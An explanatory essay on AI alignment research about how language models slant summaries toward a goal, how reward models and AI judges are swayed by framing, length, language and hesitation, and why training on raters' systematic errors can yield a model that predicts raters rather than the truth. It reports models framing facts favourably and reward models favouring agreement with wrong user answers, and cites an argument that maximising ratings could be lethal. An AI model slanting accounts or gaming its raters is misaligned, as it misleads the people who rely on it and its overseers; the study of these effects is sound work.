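Selection scores changed very little. Dropping one adverse fact changes a summary's selection score by a third, so the mean change of 0.006 amounts to about one omission in every 54 summaries. Even the largest change, for the smaller Llama model, amounts to about one in 11. The mean change in framing is equivalent to one mention in five going from neutral to favourable wording. Framing changed significantly in all 12 configurations, ordering in 11 and emphasis in seven.

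The insurance plan is an example of these changes. Both summaries mentioned all six facts. The neutral one reported an annual out-of-pocket maximum of $8,900 and warned that costs could be unpredictable. The one written for the enrolment programme called the maximum "just $8,900". The plan covered out-of-network treatment only in listed emergencies, and the enrolment summary presented this restriction as an "emergency safety net". It also claimed that the restriction kept premiums low, which was not among the facts. The five measures do not count unsupported claims like this one, which a summary can contain in addition to a slant.

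"Framing" is broader here than in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, where the two wordings were meant to be equivalent. The word "just", for example, adds an opinion about the price. Ordering and emphasis are forms of selective description, since they change which true statements stand out. In these results, the models mostly described things selectively by arranging and stressing facts rather than by omitting them, so the results don't show that selective description is harmless.

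### Why the models left so little out

The task probably explains much of the low omission rate. The models received six facts of about ten words each, and nothing in the prompt forced them to leave any out, whereas the decorator had room for only three. A model summarising a 200-page inspection report in a paragraph must omit nearly everything, and its choice of facts could matter much more than its adjectives. JANUS is good evidence that a goal doesn't make these models hide facts when they are given only a handful, but it provides little evidence about what they select from a long document.

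The goal also affected which facts the models included. Under the neutral prompt, they omitted 0.40 per cent of the adverse facts. With a goal in the prompt, they omitted 1.48 per cent, nearly four times as many, while their omissions of favourable facts rose from 0.69 to 1.15 per cent. The share of summaries that included all six facts fell from 96.8 to 92.9 per cent. These changes are small, but omitting a single important fact, such as the damp wall, can change the verdict.

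The results suggest that raters shouldn't rely only on checking whether a summary is complete, because most of the slanted summaries would pass. The unravelling argument doesn't protect against these summaries either, because it gives readers a reason to suspect omissions, and here the writer has disclosed everything. However, a complete summary does give the rater a chance to ignore the slant. A landlord who sees all six facts and values them as in the first table will reach a total of zero, whatever their order and wording. The slant can change the verdict only if it changes the values, for instance by making a −3 feel like a −1, or if the landlord stops reading after the good news.

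### How far to trust the measurements

A small language model, Qwen3-8B, did the scoring. It agreed with a human check on 97.8 per cent of decisions when matching sentences to facts, but on only 79 of 100 mentions when scoring framing. When Giannouris and colleagues rescored framing for two models with a larger Llama model, the effects grew from 0.185 to 0.294 and from 0.234 to 0.315. The direction of the framing result therefore looks secure, but its size depends on which model does the scoring.

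The goal wasn't the only difference between the two prompts, since only the neutral one told the model to use nothing but the facts provided. When the researchers removed that sentence and retested two models, framing hardly changed, and ordering moved less than before but still significantly. The prompt with the goal also assigned a professional role, so the study can't separate the effect of the goal of increasing enrolments from the effect of writing as an enrolment specialist.

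Neither larger size nor a reasoning mode reliably made models more neutral. With reasoning on, the average change across the five measures rose from 0.064 to 0.114 for DeepSeek v4 but fell from 0.078 to 0.067 for the largest Qwen model. The scenario's field made more difference. Summaries for media, workplace and finance scenarios changed the most, and those for legal scenarios hardly changed in most models.

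These scores all describe the text, and a slanted text does not always produce a slanted verdict. Giannouris and colleagues made one check with human readers. Two annotators compared the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest distortion scores and the 25 with the lowest, without knowing which prompt had produced which summary. In 56 per cent of the high-scoring pairs and 14 per cent of the low-scoring ones, they judged that the summary written for a goal gave a better impression than the evidence warranted. So the scores correspond to something people can notice. But the annotators had all six facts and were looking for a misleading impression, whereas a rater normally sees only the summaries and has to say which is better. Measuring the effect on such a rater's verdict would require an experiment in which separate groups read the neutral and the slanted summary and then judge the insurance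 plan itself.

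## Whether the classifier predicts the rater or tracks what the rater meant

If a landlord gives approval because of a slanted report, that approval goes into the training data along with the deserved ones. A classifier that fits the data well may have learned to predict whether a wall is sound or whether this landlord will approve. Both predictions would be the same for most walls, so the labels may not be enough to tell which one the classifier has learned.

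The difference matters only when the classifier can detect something that the rater missed. It can't do that with two identical photographs, but it might if the decorator's file also contained readings from a moisture meter, which the landlord can't interpret and ignores. A classifier given the whole file could learn to detect damp from the readings or to ignore them as the landlord does. Similar outcomes are possible for a reward model that scores text when an answer contains an arithmetic error that the rater overlooked.

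### The translator and the simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the two possibilities with a diamond in a vault. A prediction model receives camera footage of the vault and a planned sequence of actions by the security system, and predicts what the camera will show next. To predict well, it needs information about the vault that isn't in the footage. The developers then train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the training answers, but only for simple cases where they are confident about what happened.

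Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on these cases:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the room into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the points that make up the diamond and reports where they are.
- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

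Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a good fake. If asked whether the diamond is safe, the human simulator answers yes because the footage still shows a diamond on the pedestal, while the direct translator answers no because the predictor's calculations include the swap. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which it is gone. The footage is identical in both, so the human simulator has to give the same answers.

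If every training label is correct, the two reporters fit the data equally well. Which reporter results then depends on the training method's *inductive bias*, meaning its tendency to settle on some of the functions that fit the data and not others. Lang, Foote and colleagues show that verdicts from raters with a partial view can fit several accounts of what those raters value, which leaves a similar choice open.

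An inductive bias towards simple functions could favour either reporter. Christiano, Cotra and Xu work through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The people in their example see only how many cells are on in each thousand-by-thousand block. They sort what they see into types of object, and know for instance that type D moves diagonally. The direct translator has to contain the exact cell pattern behind each type, and the human simulator the people's rules about how objects behave. If the patterns are large and the rules are short, the human simulator is simpler.

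*Core assumptions of ELK*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the direct translator also requires the predictor to have some natural counterpart to the human idea of a diamond. Otherwise there may be no natural difference between the two reporters, and no method could select the right one. The predictor probably has such a counterpart for diamonds, but it is less obvious that it has one for "a good outcome".

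### Systematic errors break the tie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that raters' mistakes favour the function that predicts the rater. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, he describes these mistakes as "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If the errors follow a pattern, a function that models the raters' psychology, including their mistakes, will predict ratings better than one that reports what the raters really want.

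In the moisture-reading example, we can compare a function that tracks damp with one that predicts the landlord's verdicts, using 10,000 labelled walls. Each function assigns a probability of 95 per cent to the verdict it predicts. As in the Bradley-Terry fit, the penalty for each label is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to it, which is 0.05 when the label matches the prediction and 3.00 when it doesn't.

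| Errors among the 10,000 labels | Total penalty, tracks damp | Total penalty, predicts the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| None | 513 | 513 |
| 100 random slips | 807 | 807 |
| 100 approvals of damp walls with fresh paint | 807 | 513 |

The rater's random mistakes lower both functions' scores equally, because neither function can predict them. The freshly painted walls lower only the score of the function that tracks damp, even though it classifies every one of them correctly.

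Item 20 also includes the claim that perfectly maximising the ratings would kill the people who give them. That claim is about what a powerful AI would do to get high ratings, and the argument about classifiers doesn't depend on it.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns the best predictor, which training may not find. Many training methods penalise complexity, explicitly or in effect. Suppose that predicting the landlord requires an extra rule, "ignore the meter if the paint looks clean", and that the method deducts 50 points for it. The rule raises the score by 2.94 points for each freshly painted damp wall, so it takes about 17 such walls to offset the penalty. To collect that many, the developer needs about 1,700 labels if such walls make up 1 per cent of them, and about 170,000 if they make up 0.01 per cent.

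Christiano, Cotra and Xu agree that any systematic error could favour the human simulator. But they expect a training method that favours the direct translator when the labels are perfect to tolerate a few errors. For instance, if 10,000 examples are enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be harmless. They think developers could reach very low error rates by having people label only the cases they are sure about, and by rechecking or discarding labels with an unusually large influence on the result.

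This seems plausible for a diamond on a pedestal, but much less so for verdicts on persuasive text. In Rogers and colleagues' staged land negotiation, 92 per cent of the sellers who heard the palter failed to recognise the buyer's plan. If one answer in a hundred contained a palter that worked this well, about 0.9 per cent of the labels would be wrong, more than 90 times the limit in the example. The sellers would also have been confident, so asking raters to skip cases they are unsure about would not remove these errors.

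### What more examples can and can't fix

Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, couldn't see why a reward model that was slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. He asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth about this in a dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023).

Wentworth replies that a reward model can be slightly wrong everywhere without much harm, but that in many situations human ratings are very far from what people want. He describes a visit to a theme park where queues took up 95 per cent of his time but only about 30 per cent of his memory of the day, so a rating given afterwards would be a rating of the memory.

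Wentworth expects a capable network to form a concept of happiness much like the human one, even without labels, but he doesn't expect training on ratings to make the network aim at that concept. The network will also model the process that produces the ratings, and "in any cases where the two differ during training", it gets more reward by following the ratings. He is discussing an AI that makes plans, but the point applies even more directly to a classifier, which is trained only to match the labels.

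Tyre suggests that enough examples might determine the concept anyway. He imagines giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, including borderline cases. The AI would only have to learn a concept that is right in every respect that matters, not his exact concept. He wouldn't mind if it counted computer emulations of people as happy, for example, but he would be horrified if it counted unconscious copies that only acted as if they were having fun.

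A trillion examples would help if the classifier's mistakes came from a shortage of data, but not if they came from systematic labelling errors like the one with the robot hand. If one label in a million is wrong in the same recognisable way, a trillion labels contain a million such errors. If the unconscious copies behave exactly like people, a rater who reads about their behaviour will approve of the copies as well as the people, however many examples there are.

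Tyre also suggests that networks may learn simple ideas first. "Don't hurt people" is much simpler than a detailed model of the rating process, so a network could learn it before it can model raters at all. He isn't sure the simple idea would last. Each later example fits the rating process at least as well, so long training might eventually replace the simple idea. By the end of the dialogue he tentatively accepts Wentworth's argument, though he expects real AI systems to develop in ways that neither of them has predicted.

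They also discuss raters who know everything and so would never approve of a bad outcome by mistake. A network would gain nothing by following these raters' ratings instead of the intended concept. But Wentworth points out that this only restores the tie between the two. Training still wouldn't determine whether the network had learned "happy humans" or "ratings indicating happy humans", and these could differ in new situations.

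### Training on wrong labels

Networks can learn despite many random labelling errors. In one older experiment, they learned to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one. This worked as long as the correct label was slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Systematic errors can break that condition, because raters then give the same wrong label to most cases of a certain kind.

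*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar test on reward models. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons, and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 10 per cent of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong for DeBERTa, and about 33 per cent for the larger Gemma-2-2B.

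With half of the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, but longer answers still tended to get higher scores. The correlation between length and score was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels, although the paper uses different symbols for the two figures and may have calculated them differently.

These errors were random, so the experiment can't show whether a reward model copies a rater's mistaken beliefs. It does show that a developer who checks only accuracy could miss a lot of label corruption. It also suggests that the classifier may rely on a surface feature instead of tracking quality or predicting the rater. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found signs of this in trained preference models, whose choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with features such as padding, compared with −0.12 for human choices.

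*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains why systematic errors should be harder to remove, focusing on errors caused by the condition raters are in when they judge. These errors push verdicts in a consistent direction, concentrate on certain kinds of prompt, and can affect many raters at once. If they lead raters to favour particular phrases, a reward model may learn to score those phrases higher. The paper cites evidence from other kinds of supervised learning that a larger dataset doesn't reliably prevent this. It presents the effect on reward models as likely but doesn't measure it.

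A synthetic test designed for *ABC-Align* (2026) lets us roughly calculate how much harm a systematic error does. Each item is a list of 20 random numbers, and its true value is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher compares items using the true weights plus an offset in one random direction, and the researchers can set the size of the offset.

With a push of size 1, the teacher's weights typically point about 13 degrees away from the true ones, which implies that the teacher picks the worse item in about 7 per cent of comparisons. With a push of 4.5, the angle is about 45 degrees and the error rate about 25 per cent. A classifier that also uses a weighted sum, and learns only from this teacher's labels, will approach the teacher's weights as the labels accumulate, so its error rate will settle near the teacher's. A preference for simplicity can't help, because the teacher's function is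 exactly as simple as the true one.

### Students that outperform their teachers

Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* gives more support to Tyre's side. In the standard experiment, researchers train a small language model on a task, have it label new examples, and then train a larger model on those labels. The larger model can end up more accurate than the small one.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60 per cent accuracy can reach 75 per cent by training on the labels of a teacher with 70 per cent. A student that predicted the teacher perfectly would score 70. To reach 75, the student must disagree with the teacher in at least 5 per cent of cases and be right more often than the teacher in those cases.

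The paper looks for the explanation in what the student knows and the teacher doesn't, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites work from 2025 showing that the gains depend on both accuracy and how well the teacher and student complement each other.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse simple mathematical models and find three ways in which a student can beat its teacher:

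- If the teacher has fitted its own data too closely, a student with a suitable penalty on complexity can compensate.
- A student can also do better if its penalty suits the true pattern more closely than the teacher's does.
- A student can learn the easy features of a task from the teacher's labels and use its own broader training to learn hard features that the teacher can't capture.

So a network's preferences and earlier training can correct some errors in its labels, as Tyre hoped. But *Accuracy Is Not Value* reports that, in existing theory, the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A small model's mistakes may often be too irregular for a larger model to reproduce. Yudkowsky's argument is about human errors with short descriptions, and a large network can easily represent a rule like "approve anything with clean paint". Success with small models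 as teachers is therefore weak evidence that a network would filter out the regular mistakes of human raters.

The length of training also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) combines theory with experiments on language models and concludes that too much training makes the strong model overfit the weak labels. This resembles Tyre's worry that a model might learn a simple, correct idea first and lose it later. A developer could stop training early but would need some reliable labels to know when.

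### Looking for the concept inside the network

Researchers can use *probes* to test Wentworth's distinction between the concepts a network has and the ones that determine its output. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes probes as classifiers built from a language model's internal states as it processes labelled statements. If a probe can tell whether new statements are true, the internal states contain information about truth, whatever the model outputs.

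Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the right answer. The researchers measured this with AUROC, a score for how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than the ones used to train it.

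These models had learned a pattern of errors without losing the right answers, which fits Wentworth's view that a network can have the intended concept while its output follows something else. But the name marked exactly when the models should be wrong. Raters' mistakes have no such marker, so a network trained on them may not separate the truth from the mistakes as clearly.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found a similar separation without a keyword. It used one probe for truth and another to distinguish plausible falsehoods that people of a past era believed from statements classed as false for that era. The two probes pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so the models seem to represent what people believed separately from what is true. A network like this has some of what both a direct translator and a human simulator would need.

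*Social Priors* (2026) tested whether a probe for truth still works after fine-tuning. The researchers fitted the probe on the original Qwen3-32B model, using statements about cities and translations, and then applied it to 15 fine-tuned models. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. But with the threshold set to accept only 1 per cent of false statements, it typically recognised just half of the true ones. The researchers had also chosen subjects that the fine-tuning texts didn't discuss, so the result provides little evidence about whether such a probe would work on subjects where the training labels are wrong.

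A probe is also a classifier trained on labels, so it can have the same problem as the classifier it is meant to check. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that probes can pick up the dataset makers' labelling choices instead of what the model represents as true. Probes also label every statement true or false, even contested claims and statements about things that never appeared in the model's training data. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* notes that its own probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

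Researchers can check labels for statements about cities and translations against an atlas or a dictionary. Developers have no such reference for good and bad outcomes, so they would probably have to train the probe on people's verdicts. If the labels were the landlord's approvals, the probe would find whatever in the network best predicted approval, which might again be a representation of clean paint.

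## Presentation effects measured in reward models and AI judges

Researchers can test a trained scorer directly by changing an item's presentation but not its content and comparing the scores. The first well-known moral classifiers scored short descriptions of everyday conduct. The ETHICS dataset, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, includes pairs of brief scenarios ranked by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an online model trained on about 1.7 million human judgments, many of them about situations described in a single sentence. Users soon found that small additions could reverse its ratings. It rated genocide as wrong, but as acceptable "if it makes everybody happy". That phrase adds a claim as well as a pleasant tone, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of wording. Later tests controlled the content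 more carefully.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten openly available reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All of them did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as one unit, and each vocabulary has roughly 128,000 or 256,000. The scores rank every possible one-token answer, so the ranking doesn't depend on which answers the researchers thought to try.

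Two models from the same developer produced very different rankings. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The other ranked "freedom" first and fragments of computer code near the bottom. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of the training data.

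The researchers then compared the scores with a dictionary that rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Scores rose with the rating, and they rose more steeply among positive words than among negative ones. Eight of the ten models showed this pattern, and nine did when the prompt said "best" instead of "greatest". When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words got the higher scores, and on average scores changed more steeply among those words. This reversal is less secure, because only five of the ten models showed it individually.

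A good scorer should do some of this, because hardly any negative word is a sensible answer to a question about the best thing ever, and it matters little which of two gets the lower score. Christian and colleagues are more concerned about how developers collect labels. Developers ask raters which response is better, not which is worse, and the choice of question can affect what people notice. For example, suppose people are offered an exciting holiday with many attractions and many drawbacks, or a plainer one near home. They tend to pick the exciting one both when asked which they would prefer and when asked which they would cancel. If raters behave the same way, their labels may teach a reward model to make fine distinctions among good answers but only crude ones among harmful answers.

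The researchers didn't test this explanation, because they didn't train a reward model on answers to "Which is worse?". When raters compare two responses, choosing the better one also identifies the worse one, so the new wording would change the labels only if it changed the raters' choices. The wording could have that effect, since people give inconsistent answers when asked whether to allow something and whether to forbid it.

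A comparison with human rankings gives some support to the concern about bad outcomes, which matters because a classifier of outcomes that is unreliable on the worst ones would be a poor safeguard. Visitors to the website EloEverything see two things, people or concepts and choose which they rank higher. Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices and had the reward models score the same items. The average rank correlation between people and models was 0.29, so they agreed on the order of about 65 pairs in 100. Agreement was weaker among the 100 items that people ranked lowest (0.08) than among the 100 they ranked highest (0.19). People put the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher. The human rankings are an imperfect standard because the visitors were volunteers who saw pictures and could ask for more context.

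A developer also can't measure badness by reversing a "best" ranking. Many tokens, such as bits of code, scored low as answers to both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored high on both.

Common words tended to get higher scores than rare ones. The link was statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, which might explain the result for the first two prompts. After Christian and colleagues controlled for each word's sentiment, the link remained significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". Sentiment therefore accounts for much of the apparent preference for common words only in answers about good things. They suspect that the rest of the preference comes from the language models that reward models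 are built on, because those language models learn to predict likely text.

### Biases that precede the labels

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) later tested that suspicion for values instead of word frequency. It compared reward models built on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, relationships with others ("love", "friends"). Across 27 positive prompts such as "the greatest thing ever", the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Across 27 negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

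The underlying language models showed the same split before reward-model training. Given the same prompts, Llama gave relatively high probability to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in those trained only to predict text.

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, one from a Llama model and one from a Gemma model, using the same comparisons and training settings. Because the raters' verdicts were identical, any remaining difference between the two must come from the starting models. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, larger datasets reduced the gap, and overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

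Two other results suggest this number isn't a general rule. A reward model built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from both of the others after 100,000 comparisons. A pair of existing reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their developers had used a training method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

The study shows that two developers could buy the same labels from the same raters and end up with classifiers that rank outcomes differently. It can't determine which ranking is correct, because nobody has the right answer to whether love is greater than freedom. The difference between the classifiers may still come from people, who wrote most of the text that language models learn from, but those writers weren't judging outcomes for a developer.

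### The same answer in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of an answer affects its score. They used the questions and answers in RewardBench and a multilingual version of it, which together cover the same content in 23 languages. Four reward models scored the answers, and four general language models, prompted to act as judges, rated them from 1 to 5.

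The judges' average marks differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest marks, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The reward models showed a similar pattern, and English scored lowest. In general, the less text a language has on the web, the higher its scores (a rank correlation of −0.81 for the reward models). Clumsy translation is an unlikely explanation, because it should lower an answer's score.

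The usual accuracy test doesn't detect this problem because it measures how often the better of two answers in the same language gets the higher score, and a shift that affects both answers equally leaves their order unchanged. But developers also apply thresholds to scores, for instance to block harmful answers. Zhou and colleagues set a single threshold at the median for each model and type of task. On safety questions, one Llama-based reward model ordered 93 per cent of English pairs and 87 per cent of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet 23 per cent of the English answers passed the threshold, compared with 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. One bad answer, which accepted the premise that free speech leads to hate speech, scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

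Such a gap can survive training because the Bradley-Terry penalty depends only on differences between scores. If every comparison is within one language, adding 8 points to every Ukrainian score leaves the penalty unchanged. These comparisons therefore can't determine how high one language's scores should be relative to another's, no matter how many labels the developer collects or how careful the raters are.

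This can't be the whole explanation, because the prompted judges scored on a fixed scale and showed a similar bias. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models score more generously when they are less certain what good text looks like. They found that scores rose with several measures of uncertainty, but language still made a difference after they controlled for uncertainty. They also found the bias in GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, which the paper calls frontier judges, though both model families include larger models. Average scores from these two judges varied across languages by 0.55 to 1.28 points.

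### Rewriting the answer or the goal

Rewriting answers within one language can change which of two answers a reward model ranks higher, as well as their scores. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to RewardBench pairs. Each change should leave the better answer better, and they counted how often a reward model still ranked it higher. Some changes were paraphrases. Others added typing errors, extra spaces or ten quotation marks on each side, and some were more adversarial, such as marking every line of good code with the comment "bad". The table gives the results for one reward model that the team trained in the standard way.

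| Type of task | Accuracy on the original pairs | Drop after all changes | Drop after paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 15.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 16.6 points | 6.6 points |
| Safety | 84.6% | 9.2 points | 11.8 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 20.7 points | 4.9 points |

The last column is the most relevant to framing. Its figures probably understate how often the model changed its choice, because a pair that went from wrong to right cancels one that went from right to wrong. On the other hand, a language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some may not preserve the meaning exactly.

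In RewardBench, every correct solution to a mathematical problem puts the final answer in a box, and every incorrect one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two layouts, a reward model's accuracy could fall from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. A reward model can therefore get a high score on the benchmark partly by recognising the box.

The wording of the goal matters too. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges recordings of real robots and a sentence describing the task, such as putting a radish in a bowl. The judges scored the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The benchmark has 2,390 recordings and 21,673 paraphrases of their goals, about nine per recording. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that at least one of three language models flagged as changing the meaning. In a sample of 210, this process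 caught 24 of the 25 paraphrases that human annotators judged to have a different meaning.

Jeung and colleagues counted a score of 1 or 2 as failure and 4 or 5 as success. The figures below are for their most demanding paraphrases, which turned a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse.

| Judge | Recordings judged both a failure and a success | Paraphrases that reversed the original verdict |
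|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 30.0% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.4% | 4.7% |
| RoboReward-8B | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| RoboReward-4B | 8.6% | 4.5% |

The first column of percentages is much higher because a recording counts if even one of its roughly nine scores is contradictory. The two RoboReward models are small but trained specifically to score robot recordings, and their scores were also much closer to the human ones. Jeung and colleagues conclude that this training matters more for stability than model size does. But the comparison isn't entirely even, because RoboReward's developers also built the collection the recordings came from, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three models that filtered the paraphrases.

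### Length, hesitation and agreement

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them close to the best available, for known biases. To test for length bias, they used school mathematics problems, where a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each model compared an incorrect solution of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words, and then with a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words.

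An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the correct solution about half the time when the two solutions were similar in length, but much more often when the correct one was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to reject a correct solution if it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected and so caused the bias against it.

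A link between length and score isn't always a bias, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words add real content, and that this rise flattens beyond about 100 tokens. The mathematics test avoids this ambiguity because the padding doesn't affect whether the solution is correct.

To test the effect of hesitation, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. The phrase tells the reader something about the writer's confidence, so a scorer that can identify the right answer could reasonably score the confident version higher. But it should still rank a hesitant correct answer above a confident wrong one, and the reward models often did the reverse. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was hesitant.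 They also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt, which rewards a writer for hiding uncertainty.

Fein and colleagues also tested questions that included the user's own suggested answer, using only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured agreeing with it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers could reduce the effects of length and hesitation by removing a single pattern from a model's internal calculations, but this didn't work for agreement. Any change that weakened the preference for agreeing with wrong suggestions also weakened it for correct ones or had other drawbacks.

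### Framing benchmarks for language models

Developers now often use language models in place of human raters, so it matters whether framing affects these models too. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each involved a decision with a 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent chance of success. One version of the prompt gave this chance, another gave the chance of not succeeding, and a third used neutral wording, making 2,880 prompts in all. Seven language models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

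Switching between the success and failure versions changed the answer in 32.4 per cent of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" accounted for only 0.63 per cent. Most of the other changes were towards caution when the prompt mentioned failure, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". The rate of change ranged from 22 per cent for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of these changes might be chance. Zhang and colleagues checked this with three of the models by repeating each prompt three times. Answers differed much more often between the two framings than between repetitions of the same prompt. When the researchers wrote the probabilities in a standard form, the rate of change in this test fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent, which suggests that the wording of the probability caused most of the changes.

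Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Framing Matters* that framing changed a model's choice in 28.6 per cent of cases on average. Their benchmark has 24,070 dilemmas about morality, medical priorities, court cases and conflicting duties. They also tested plain paraphrases with no intended slant. The table averages their results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| What the framing changed | Choices changed by framing | Choices changed by plain paraphrase |
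|---|---|---|
| Values emphasised in the story | 41% | 20% |
| Short-term or long-term consequences | 30% | 20% |
| Vividness | 13% | 15% |

An ordinary paraphrase would therefore still produce more than half of the headline figure. Vivid wording had no additional effect. Emphasizing values had the largest effect, but some of those rewrites may change the facts. One of the paper's examples turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably treat these as different posts.

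*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tests questions that contain an assumption, such as "Is this a consumer question?" asked about a case that belongs under another heading. The study expanded 756 cases into 54,756 questions and tested nine open models. It found that a model could have high average accuracy but hardly ever answer every version of a question correctly. This standard is strict because each case in the yes-or-no part has at least 54 versions. A model that was right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 54 correctly in only about 6 per cent of cases.

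In these benchmarks, models give advice, make choices or answer questions rather than score other models' answers. The results make it likely that an AI judge would be sensitive to framing, but the language and robot studies are more direct evidence about judging.

### Tracing a bias to its source

A developer who finds one of these biases needs to know where it came from. Better instructions for raters won't help if the bias was already in the language model. One way to find out is to change the labels and the starting model separately. Suppose a developer trains four classifiers to score reports about damp walls, using two language models and two groups of raters. One group sees only the decorator's report, and the other also sees a moisture reading. The invented figures below show how much higher each classifier scores "90 per cent dry" than "10 per cent damp" for the same wall:

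| | Raters see only the report | Raters also see the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Language model A | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Language model B | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Giving raters the reading lowers the bias by 0.6 with either language model, so that part came from the raters' lack of information. Replacing model A with model B lowers it by 0.2 with either set of labels, so that part came from the language model. Christian and colleagues' training experiment with Llama and Gemma corresponds to comparing the two rows.

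The amount of data can also help identify a bias's source. An inherited bias should tend to shrink as labels accumulate, as the gap between Llama and Gemma did, whereas a bias from raters' systematic errors should not. A developer can also compare the raters' and the classifier's choices on the same pairs. If the classifier favours padding and the raters don't, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found on average, the raters' overall preference can't explain the bias, though the classifier may have picked up a misleading pattern in their labels.

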